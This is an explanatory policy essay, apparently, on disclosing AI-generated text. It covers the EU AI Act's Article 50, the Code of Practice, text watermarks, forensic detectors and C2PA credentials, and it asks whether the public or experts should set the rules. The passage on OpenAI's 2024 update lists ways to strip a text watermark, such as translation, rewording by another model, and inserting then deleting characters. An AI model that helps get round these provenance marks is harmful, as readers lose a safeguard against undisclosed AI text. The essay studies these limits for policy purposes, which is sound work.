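# Should the public decide whether AI text is disclosed, or is it a technical question?

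## How AI text is marked, labelled and detected

Disclosure of AI text is any way for someone to learn that an AI system wrote or altered a piece of writing. It may be a notice that readers see or a signal that only software can detect. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required both in certain cases under the transparency rules of the AI Act, its general AI law. Companies that supply AI systems must mark the text those systems generate, and some publishers must tell readers when text is AI-generated. People disagree over whether the public should settle such rules or leave them to engineers as a technical matter. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the techniques can do and what the law already requires.

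### One paragraph's route to a web page

Suppose an editor at a local news site asks a chatbot for a paragraph about lead in the town's drinking water. The chatbot writes 180 words. The editor copies them into the site's publishing software and puts the page online, where a reader sees it the next morning.

The first chance to disclose AI text comes when the chatbot writes it. The company that runs the chatbot can build in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the word choices that readers cannot see but a matching detector can find. The editor would unknowingly copy the watermark along with the words. If the editor had also asked for a chart of lead levels as an image, the company could have attached a content credential, which is signed information about where the file came from. The paragraph gets no credential because it leaves the chatbot as plain text.

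The news site can add a label, a notice that readers can see, such as the letters "AI" beside the headline. Without a label, the article looks ordinary, but a reader can still paste the paragraph into a forensic detector, a program that uses style to assess whether a text is AI-written. This requires no help from the chatbot company or the site. Checking for the watermark is harder because it requires a watermark detector, which uses the company's secret key. The company controls access to the detector within limits set by EU rules.

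### Why a credential works for files and not for bare text

Content credentials follow an open standard called C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). A credential is stored in a file's metadata, the information attached to a file but not part of its visible contents. According to a help page from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, it can record which tool created the file and when, along with other details of its history. The issuer signs this record cryptographically so that software can detect later tampering. Camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the same standard, so a credential alone does not show that a file was made with AI.

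Metadata is easily lost, however. Converting or re-saving a file can strip it, and a screenshot does not carry it over. Bare text has no metadata at all. When the editor copies the paragraph, the computer copies only the characters, so even a paragraph from a signed document would reach the web page unsigned.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the EU Code) allows for this. Companies that follow it normally apply at least two layers of machine-readable marking. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that one layer is enough for free-form text, meaning bare text in a chat or on a web page, because such text cannot carry metadata. The remaining layer is a watermark, which the Code requires only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. By the usual rule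 of thumb, 200 tokens is about 150 English words, so the editor's 180 words just pass the threshold. If the chatbot had written 120 words, the Code would not have required any mark.

### What a watermark and a forensic detector each pick up

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the watermark used for the company's Claude models. A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" fit, and the model ordinarily uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The result looks just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can test whether the words match the choices the key would have produced. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from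 the digits of pi instead of dice. The game plays the same, but an observer who knows pi and has a list of the moves can work out where they came from.

The watermark is a pattern in the words themselves and uses no hidden characters, so it survives copying and pasting. It is weaker where the wording is forced. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark cannot affect the choice of word. Short passages give the detector little evidence, and a complete rewrite removes the pattern.

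The watermark also tracks who chose the words, which is slightly different from authorship. If the editor writes the paragraph and asks Claude to correct only the grammar, nearly every word is still the editor's and the mark may be too faint to find. If the editor writes it in Polish and asks Claude for an English version, the English text carries a watermark throughout because Claude chose every word, although the facts and the argument are the editor's. Anthropic accepts that a positive result cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A negative result is even less conclusive, because each company has its own key and Claude's detector finds nothing in a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote.

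Forensic detectors need no key, so they can check text from any source. Anthropic mentions one commercial product, Pangram, and gives examples of habits such software can pick up, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". But a resemblance to AI prose is weaker evidence than a match with a secret key, since a person may happen to write that way. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that the EU Code does not yet treat forensic detection as reliable enough. The European scheme therefore relies mainly on watermarks and labels.

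### What Article 50 requires

The AI Act divides the work between providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and deployers, the people or bodies that use them professionally. In the example, the chatbot company is the provider and the news site is the deployer. The editor is not a separate deployer, being an employee who acts on the site's instructions. Someone who uses a chatbot only for private purposes is not a deployer either. The European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that a provider outside Europe has the same duties if people use its system's output in the EU.

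Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate or manipulate, so that software can detect the output as artificial. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (usable across different companies' tools) as far as is technically feasible. The duty applies whatever a text is about, but it excludes source code and a few other kinds of output.

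Article 50(4) applies to deployers and covers much less text. Deployers must clearly label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Text about lead in drinking water would count because it concerns public health. No label is required if someone is legally responsible for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. An editor who checks the lead figures against the town's report can therefore publish without a label, but correcting only the spelling is not enough. The watermark stays in the text whether or not a label is required, so machines may be able to read a mark in a paragraph that has no label for readers.

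Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information in a clear and distinguishable manner, at the latest when they first interact with the system or encounter the content. The EU Code turns this into placement rules under which readers must be able to recognise a label at once, without clicking on anything. The Code supplies three EU icons, which deployers may replace with an equivalent of their own. For deepfakes, the Commission also concludes that a deployer cannot simply rely on the provider's invisible mark, since people would need a special tool to perceive it.

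All of these duties began on 2 August 2026, except that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market before August. Deployers got no extension, but they don't have to label text from before August. Signatories of the EU Code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that a person with a suspicious text doesn't have to try each company's detector in turn.

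The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems, including those, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model.

### The status of the Code and the guidelines

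Article 50 itself names no technique. The detail sits in two further documents, neither of which binds anyone in the way the Act does.

Independent experts wrote the EU Code, which appeared on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have since judged it adequate, and signatories may rely on it to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign have to prove compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include many advertising agencies and consultancies and some news outlets, such as the Lithuanian sites 15min and Delfi.

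The European Commission's guidelines interpret Article 50 and explain which systems and texts it covers. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved the wording less than two weeks before the law took effect, but put off formal adoption until translations were ready and stated that the guidelines would apply only from then. On 5 November, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in every official EU language except Romanian. The delay matters less because the guidelines are non-binding, as Stephenson Harwood's law firm commentary *EU AI Act Update* points out. Their purpose is to shape how national authorities enforce the Act.

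### What the main providers do in December 2026

The three best-known providers have all signed the EU Code, and they have carried it out in noticeably different ways.

Anthropic marks its text the most widely. Its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all 19 models in its table, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. The marking applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Users see no label and cannot switch the watermark off, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg observed. Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for a Claude content credential. The text detector is in private preview, open to bodies such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies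 that must check their own output.

Google started earliest, announcing in May 2024 that its SynthID watermark would cover text in the Gemini app and website (Google DeepMind, 2024). Anthropic has adapted the method Google later published. It is less clear whether Google also watermarks text from Gemini's API, the interface other software uses to call the model. The operator of a small European game asked about this on Google's developer forum, in a thread titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, because the game needed a compliance file under Article 50(2). Google staff replied that API text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. That reply was later corrected to say that the text does have one. When other developers asked for written confirmation for particular models, a further reply referred them to a general resource centre and noted that forum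 answers are informational. The evidence that Gemini's API text carries a watermark is therefore one corrected forum post, which is probably right but is thin support for a legal file.

Those developers also cannot test the text themselves. Google has no public tool for checking text from its hosted models, and its *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* covers only those three media. The developers read the Commission's guidelines as letting a business rely on marking by the model's maker only if detection is also available, so they see the missing tool as a legal difficulty as well as an inconvenience.

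In the summer, OpenAI's help page listed marks for images and audio only and described text as a goal. On 5 October 2026, the company set out its plans for text in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Eligible users of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding agent, would receive watermarked text in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere could switch on the watermark, which is off by default, for selected models. Nothing changes by default outside the EU, which OpenAI says gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Researchers and expert organisations can apply for approval to use the detector. OpenAI has kept it off the public web because it could miss watermarks or raise false alarms, while its checking tools for images and audio are open to everyone.

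So an editor in Chicago who asks Claude for the paragraph on lead gets watermarked text, while one who asks ChatGPT usually does not. Before the law, companies had a commercial reason not to watermark text. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Commenting on the survey, the programmer Willison (2024) called watermarking a competitive disadvantage. A legal duty on every provider in the EU market removes much of that disadvantage there, but not elsewhere.

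The editor's choice of chatbot makes little difference to the news site's reader, because none of the three companies gives the general public a way to check text for its watermark. Unless the site adds a label, the reader can only use forensic detectors or guess.

### The decisions inside the question

In the example, deciding whether AI text is disclosed involves at least five separate decisions, and making one does not settle the others. A law could require watermarks in every text but keep all the detectors closed, or require labels without regulating watermarks.

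- Whether to disclose at all. Someone has to decide that readers, or at least some institutions, should be able to find out that AI had a part in a text. Until August 2026 companies and publishers in the EU mostly decided this for themselves.
- Which texts to cover. Article 50(2) takes in most generated text and Article 50(4) only certain published text that no one has properly reviewed. The line could run elsewhere, for instance around all news, or around anything that AI has translated.
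- By what means. A label informs every reader but depends on the publisher. A watermark needs no action from the publisher, but it informs only those with a detector, and a content credential is of no use for bare text.
- With what error. Any detector sometimes flags a text wrongly and sometimes misses one, and fewer mistakes of one kind generally mean more of the other. With its detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, OpenAI still missed roughly a fifth of watermarked 200-token passages on psychology.
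- Who may check. The detector can be open to everyone, to a list of approved bodies, or to the provider alone, and a watermark is worth little to anyone who cannot use the detector.

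## The case for a public decision

People who want the public to decide treat disclosure as a question of what readers and writers owe each other. They argue that engineers can report how well a watermark works, but that their training gives them no special authority to decide who should bear the harm from false alarms. This view comes from democratic theory, and few writers have applied it to AI text. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that, because people disagree deeply about values, AI should follow principles that people of different outlooks could accept as fair. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues described public influence over AI governance as one meaning of "democratising" AI, alongside wider access to the technology and a share in its profits. Both works concern AI in general, so using them to argue for a public decision on disclosure extends their reasoning.

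### A say for the people affected

The case starts from what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people significantly affected by a rule should have a say in it. Article 50 binds only providers and deployers, but it also affects readers. When the editor asks a chatbot for a paragraph about lead in the water, the exchange is between the chatbot company and the news site, and a reader who had no part in it acts on the result. The American philosopher John Dewey used the word "public" for people like this reader, who are affected so seriously by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings that those consequences need systematic attention. Since almost everyone reads text online and more than a billion people use AI, the public for disclosure rules is close to the whole population.

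Taken literally, the principle would also require a vote on the thickness of bridge cables, which affects everyone who crosses. Supporters can answer that drivers agree on what the cables are for, while people disagree about what disclosure is for. Some readers want to know about any use of AI, others only want to know if nobody checked the facts, and some writers consider their tools a private matter. The principle therefore gives the public a say over the aims of disclosure, and over technical details only where they change whose interests the rule serves. The EU Code's threshold of 200 tokens is one such detail, because it leaves many short product reviews unmarked.

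### Interests that no test can weigh

Suppose a nurse writes a letter to the news site in Polish about the town's water and has Claude translate it. If the site finds the watermark and tells its readers, they learn something true, but the nurse loses some privacy and perhaps some credibility. Researchers can measure how many readers want this information, how often the detector makes mistakes and how much less readers trust a translated letter, but those measurements don't determine how much the readers' interest should count against the nurse's.

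Choosing how to weigh people's preferences about disclosure requires a judgement about fairness. An economist might propose asking both sides what they would pay to get their way, but this gives a rich reader's preference more weight than a poor nurse's because the rich reader can offer more. Counting each person equally would avoid that problem but ignore how strongly anyone feels.

Engineers can reduce the number of students falsely accused by making detectors more accurate, but this would not solve the nurse's case, where the detector is right. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) raises this problem in an update on text watermarks, which the company feared could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. A more accurate detector would expose more of these speakers' use of AI.

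OpenAI faced a similar conflict over images. In a case study for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidance on synthetic media, OpenAI (2024) compared metadata, which anyone can read or remove, with a detector that still works on cropped images but that OpenAI would control. In early internal tests, the detector was over 99% accurate on unmodified images from the DALL·E 3 image generator and over 95% accurate after common edits. Even with these results, OpenAI did not know whether to put accuracy and durability ahead of openness, and it asked Partnership on AI for clearer guidance on such conflicts.

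### Companies with a stake in the answer

If nobody else decides whether AI text is disclosed, AI companies do, because text stays unmarked unless they mark it. Their income depends on people who write with AI, some of whom would prefer not to disclose it. The readers and teachers who would benefit from a watermark may not be customers. A company can weigh these interests in good faith and still hear much more from one side. Courts deal with a similar problem by having even honest judges withdraw from cases in which they have a financial interest.

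If only one of several competing companies marks its text, that helps readers little because, as Willison points out, a determined cheat can switch to a model without a watermark. This is a reason for a common rule even if every company means well.

Supporters of a public decision want AI companies to give evidence but not to make the final decision. They can accept that companies have some interest in being trusted and know their systems better than outsiders do.

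### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text but had not released it. Staff had debated the project for about two years, and it had been ready for about a year, according to the article's opening, reproduced by OODA Loop. One person familiar with the matter said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Employees were torn between the company's stated commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users.

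OpenAI surveyed two groups in April 2023. In a worldwide survey, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal, as quoted by Willison. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said watermarks could put them off, and 69% thought technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations.

The worldwide survey is probably the one of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentions in its case study without giving the results. The company disclosed that it had hired a researcher in 2022 to work on text watermarking, but it did not disclose that, according to the Journal, it already had a method ready.

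A person can favour detection and still fear a false accusation, so the surveys are consistent with each other. But they supported different choices for OpenAI. The company had to decide how much weight to give its customers and how much to give everyone else, and it did so in private.

Its public explanation was more cautious than commercial. The company told TechCrunch that the method was promising but carried important risks, and it cited the likely effect on "the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI", as Ha (2024) reported in *OpenAI says it's taking a 'deliberate approach' to releasing tools*. In its own update of 4 August, OpenAI gave more detail:

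- The watermark held up well against paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between every word and then deleting the characters.
- It might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.
- Even a low rate of false positives would produce a large total across a large volume of text.
- Images, audio and video seemed riskier than text, so the company had put them first.

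The update does not mention the users who might leave.

OpenAI's technical doubts were reasonable. In October 2026 it published tests of its current watermark, textGrain, and Rijo reported that detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. The conflict of interest therefore does not prove that the company made the wrong decision in 2024. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find those doubts persuasive, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the technical or the commercial reasons mattered more.

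Some criticism of OpenAI went too far. Columbia Journalism Review discussed the company's unreleased text watermarking tool alongside a pledge that OpenAI and other companies made to the White House in 2023, to develop ways for users to know when content is AI-generated. The commitment that OpenAI quotes in its case study covers only audio and visual content, so withholding a text watermark did not break it.

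OpenAI acted after Europe had legislated. In *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), published the day after the EU Code appeared, the company supported the Code and promised that its relevant products would comply. It has since signed the Code and begun to introduce the European watermark. According to Rijo, OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source and is working with cloud companies to watermark text from OpenAI models offered through their services. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user or reveal the conversation, which addresses part of the privacy concern.

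Legislation led to this change without a citizens' panel. The episode is good evidence against leaving disclosure to one company, but it does not show how the public should take part.

### Whether the public knows enough

Most people have never heard of a token or a false positive rate, and few have time to learn. The journalist Walter Lippmann made a general version of this objection in the 1920s. *The Phantom Public* (1925, Project Gutenberg) opens by comparing the private citizen to "a deaf spectator in the back row" who cannot quite stay awake. Lippmann called the idea of a public competent to direct public affairs a "false ideal", according to New World Encyclopedia's *Walter Lippmann*. He at first wanted a specialised class of experts to govern, but by the time of *The Phantom Public* he had concluded that experts, too, were outsiders to most problems.

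Dewey replied in lectures that he published as *The Public and Its Problems* (1927, reissued in 1946). He accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis, including that the modern world had become too complicated for the public to understand even with perfect access to information, according to Standard Ebooks' *The Public and Its Problems*. But he did not think that rule by experts was the cure. He argued that if ordinary people had no chance to tell the experts what they needed, the result would be "an oligarchy managed in the interest of the few". In his example, the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Likewise, a student who has been falsely accused may know a good deal about the harm a detector's mistakes cause, without knowing how to reduce those mistakes.

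Dewey's criticism of expert rule is more convincing than his alternative. He hoped for better public debate, more education and a return to smaller communities that could manage their own affairs. Small communities have little control over a chatbot that people use all over the world.

Later democratic theorists have proposed more practical methods. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree, then repeat the survey. Fishkin reasons that one voter among millions has little incentive to study a subject, while one participant among a few hundred has a good reason to. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Open Democracy* (2020), proposing that assemblies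 of randomly selected citizens should have the power to make law. Landemore also argues that a large and varied group can reason better than a small group of experts because its members notice different things. Critics doubt that this holds for questions that depend on specialist knowledge.

An earlier OpenAI tool gives the objection some support. In January 2023 the company released a forensic detector, partly because educators wanted to know how to detect AI text. It withdrew the tool in July because of low accuracy and concern that people were relying on it for important decisions. OpenAI had clearly stated the tool's limits, but a written warning was evidently not enough. People who spend a weekend questioning engineers might do better, but the organisers would have to explain the limits of detection well. The four-to-one result in OpenAI's survey is weak guidance for the same reason.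 It measured support for the idea of a detection tool, and support for one that misses most reworded text could be much lower.

### Majorities and second-language writers

A majority may also vote for a rule that mainly burdens other people. Readers who write comfortably in their first language might happily require disclosure of all AI assistance. They would gain information, while people like the nurse would bear most of the stigma. Forensic detectors may also wrongly flag second-language writers more often than others.

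One reply is that people find it harder to dismiss a burden when someone who bears it is part of the discussion. But a random sample may not include such a person. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 100 people will include none of its members about 13% of the time, and often only one or two. Organisers can recruit more people from such a group, but they then have to decide which groups qualify.

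Even a well-chosen panel could vote against the nurse. Most democratic theorists therefore want rights that limit what a majority can do. For disclosure, these might include an exemption for translation or a right to challenge a detector's result. The risk is no smaller when a company or an expert committee decides, since second-language writers may not be represented there at all.

### Whether legislatures already speak for the public

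The European Union's elected Parliament and the governments of its member states passed the AI Act, so in one sense the European public has already decided. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a broader version of this argument in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). Himmelreich argues that wider public participation would duplicate existing institutions and take a lot of time and money, and would prefer to make government agencies more democratic instead.

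This is a strong objection to a referendum on watermarks, but a weaker one to consulting the public on the questions that legislators left open. Article 50 does not specify an acceptable rate of false accusations or who may use a detector, and the experts who wrote the EU Code filled in much of the detail. Elections give voters little influence over such points, because disclosure is one small issue among hundreds. A parliament could put a few of these questions to a randomly selected panel and keep the final vote for itself, which would be far less burdensome than the broad participation that Himmelreich criticises.

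Some decisions about disclosure never reach a parliament. OpenAI chose not to watermark ChatGPT's text by default outside the EU. A university can decide on its own whether to run essays through a forensic detector and what to do with the results. Dewey thought democracy had to extend beyond the state to schools and industry, and on that view the university's students should help make the decision.

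## The case for leaving it to engineers and standards bodies

People who want engineers and standards bodies to settle disclosure rules argue that most of the open questions depend on what the techniques can do, and that people who don't know this will write rules that fail. For example, a citizens' panel could vote to require a watermark in every sentence that AI writes, but no company could comply, because one sentence offers too few free choices of words to hold a detectable pattern. The argument doesn't assume that engineers are wiser or fairer than anyone else.

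Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act partly supports this case. It requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take into account the type of content, the cost, and the state of the art. Only someone who knows the state of the art can say what this requires in a given year. On this reading, the European Parliament and the member states decided that AI text should be detectable and left experts to work out how far.

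### Rules that nobody can follow

If companies ignore a disclosure rule that is impossible to meet, readers may trust unmarked text more than they should. If regulators enforce the rule, companies trying to meet it could make a chatbot favour certain words so strongly that its writing suffers, or set a detector to flag text on such slight evidence that more people are falsely accused.

Soon after the Parliament approved the AI Act, Lisinska and Castro (2024) warned in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* that watermarking might not be feasible or effective for some media. CCIA Europe, the technology industry's trade association, published *AI Act's Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025) while experts were drafting the EU Code. Such warnings are somewhat less credible when they come from companies that would rather not watermark,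 and text watermarks have since proved practical enough for Anthropic to apply them worldwide. But the critics were partly right, since no technique yet meets all four of the Act's criteria, according to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

Expert drafters can correct an unworkable idea before it becomes a duty. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025), in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, wanted providers to offer a signed certificate for text that cannot carry metadata. The editor at the local news site could have used it to prove that a chatbot wrote the paragraph about lead. But the certificate would have helped people who wanted to disclose their use of AI, while readers worry about people who hide it. The second draft only encouraged the certificate, and the final Code's rules on metadata leave it out.

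### Techniques that change faster than laws

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If legislators had named a technique for marking text then, they would have been guessing about products that did not yet exist. Specialists still disagree about how to classify the methods. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts them into five groups. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) calls existing classifications unclear, imprecise or incomplete, and proposes another before comparing watermarks with the Act's criteria.

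The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* leaves room for change. A provider may replace the usual two layers of marking with a single new technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique works at least as well. Providers may restrict access to their text detectors only until more reliable ones become the state of the art. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and can update it without asking the Parliament and the member states to amend the AI Act.

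Standards bodies are not always quicker than legislators, however. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been working since 2023 on standards for the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They fell so far behind that legislators postponed the rules that depend on those standards. The rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The EU Code took about nine months, but that speed was probably due more to a small team and a fixed deadline than to technical expertise.

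### Detectors that have to work together

A fact-checker who receives the paragraph about lead does not know which chatbot wrote it. More than 100 organisations have signed the Code's section for providers, and if the fact-checker had to try each one's detector, the risk of a false alarm would grow with every test. If 100 independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, the chance that at least one flags a given human-written text is about 63%.

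No company can solve this alone. To meet the Code's February deadline, signatories must adopt at least one of four solutions, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out:

- a common access method that sends a query to the relevant detectors and returns results that any checking tool can interpret;
- a signpost, which is an openly readable mark in the content that shows which detector to use;
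- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join;
- another arrangement that works comparably well.

A layperson would struggle to foresee how these differences matter. A signpost reduces false alarms because the fact-checker runs only one detector, but a mark that anyone can read may be easier to forge or remove. A common access method reduces false alarms only if its designers allow for the number of detectors it queries. A citizens' panel could reasonably insist that checking be easy, but it would have little to add about how to route the queries.

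Companies also need to choose compatible solutions. *Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, favours mature techniques that experts from around the world have developed together, partly because they prevent fragmentation.

Expert-written rules have not yet given the public much help in identifying AI text. Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, told Byrne that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. The deadline for interoperability is still two months away, but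 meeting it will not by itself open every detector to the public, because the Code lets companies restrict access to detectors for bare text.

### How six experts wrote the EU Code

The AI Office began looking for participants in September 2025. It invited AI providers, developers of marking techniques, associations of deployers, civil society organisations, academics, transparency specialists and very large online platforms. Organisations that did not meet its criteria could attend as observers and send written comments, according to the European Commission.

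The AI Office appointed six independent experts to lead the drafting. Engineers led the group on providers, which wrote the rules on watermarks. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, chaired it, with the computer scientists Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. The group on deployers, which wrote the rules on labels, had no engineers among its leaders. Its chair was Anja Bechmann, a media scholar, and its vice-chairs were Giovanni De Gregorio, who specialises in law, and Madalina Botan, who specialises in communication.

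It is unclear how many people took part. The European Commission counts over 187 participants, but Bontcheva and colleagues report 187 written submissions to a public consultation. The Commission's press release for the final version, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), mentions input from over 180 stakeholders.

The experts published their first draft in December 2025, took comments until 23 January, and held five meetings and workshops that month. Their second draft came out in March. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) say in the introduction to *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they used contributions from member states and members of the European Parliament. Another round of comments and workshops followed before the final version appeared on 10 June.

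Many of the changes made the rules lighter. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes the second draft as simpler, more flexible and less burdensome. The experts made elements that went beyond the Act voluntary. They also dropped the categories that separated AI-generated from AI-assisted content, and made logging or "fingerprinting" generated content optional, which the first draft had required where other marks fell short.

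CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage* reports that in the last round, industry representatives complained about burdens and feasibility, while civil society groups and researchers asked for stronger safeguards. The final version did not simply follow industry, since it added a commitment not to sell or promote tools meant to get round the marks.

The Commission and the AI Board then approved the Code. The European Commission reports that about half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed by the end of July were small or recently founded companies. Public bodies, including the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, signed the section for deployers. Getting so many organisations to agree, including direct competitors, is an achievement for the expert approach. It is weaker evidence that the rules are good, because signing gives companies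 an easier way to show that they comply with the law.

### Where the 200-token threshold came from

The threshold for watermarking bare text developed over the three versions of the Code. In December, Bontcheva and colleagues asked for advice on very short texts, which they thought a watermark might make much worse or less useful, and raised the possibility of a threshold. In March they exempted very short text where a watermark could not meet the reliability requirement, but gave no number. In June they set the limit at 200 tokens. According to the final Code's glossary, current techniques can mark text of that length with "at least a basic level of reliability", and the threshold should fall as methods improve.

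In August 2026 Bontcheva gave the news site Euractiv a somewhat different explanation. Critics said watermarks would make AI writing worse. Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers before setting it at 200 tokens, according to Uuk's summary of the article.

A simplified watermark shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups, favoured and unfavoured, with a new division at every step. Ordinary text lands on a favoured token half the time, and watermarked text does so, say, 60% of the time. In 200 tokens, watermarked text would average 120 favoured tokens and ordinary text 100. The count for ordinary text typically varies by about 7, the standard deviation √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), so an excess of 20 is noticeable. In 50 tokens,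 the excess is only 5 and the standard deviation is about 3.5. Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because the excess grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length.

If this detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary texts, it misses about 60% of watermarked texts at 100 tokens, 30% at 200 and 5% at 400. These numbers are invented, but the 30% is not far from the fifth of 200-token psychology passages that OpenAI's detector missed. Detection improves steadily with length, with no threshold at 200 tokens. The designer could also make the chatbot choose favoured tokens 70% of the time, which would cut the miss rate at 100 tokens to about 3%, but the chatbot would then pass over the most suitable word more often. It is therefore hard to watermark short texts reliably without affecting their wording.

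Engineers can calculate these effects, and it made sense to consult the providers, who have the best data on their own models. But the calculation does not show that 200 is the right limit. Someone who cares most about fake product reviews might accept slightly clumsier writing or a higher miss rate in return for a limit of 100. Providers have an interest in a higher limit because it leaves more of their output unmarked. The glossary gives no test results for the figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision came from measurement and how much from negotiation.

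### Who runs C2PA

For files, the drafters could rely on an existing standard. The EU Code requires signed metadata without naming a technology, but IPTC concludes that only C2PA meets the requirements. C2PA credentials work for documents such as PDFs, but not for bare text. The standard is the clearest example of a disclosure system that a private standards body controls.

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in 2021. It is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, which belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared technology projects. Members write the specification in working groups, directed by a steering committee that has included Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Truepic. Anyone can read the specification for free.

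Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have also signed the EU Code as providers, so some of the companies bound by the rules help run C2PA, the body whose standard they must use. This has practical advantages, because these companies know what their products can do and a credential is of little use if the main software makers don't support it. But neither readers nor the governments that rely on C2PA's work have a vote in it.

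C2PA decides more than file formats. It keeps a trust list of the certificate issuers whose signatures checking software should accept. A strict list makes forgery harder, but it may exclude a small newspaper or an independent software developer that cannot afford the checks. C2PA must also decide how much a credential reveals about people. If the nurse's translated letter carried a credential, one that named the nurse would be far more intrusive than one that recorded only the use of AI.

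The human-rights organisation WITNESS, which helps people to document abuses on video, has pressed C2PA on this point. It took part in C2PA's work on threats and harms and has asked for several protections:

- Credentials should show how someone made a piece of media without requiring that person's identity.
- Their use should remain optional, and a missing credential should not count as evidence of a fake.
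- The tools should work for people with old phones and poor internet connections.
- Designers should consider how a repressive government might use the system to trace journalists or activists.

The specification does not require creators to identify themselves and lets them redact some information. This suggests that a standards body can respond to concerns about rights. WITNESS could advise the large companies on the steering committee but could not overrule them.

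### Value choices under technical names

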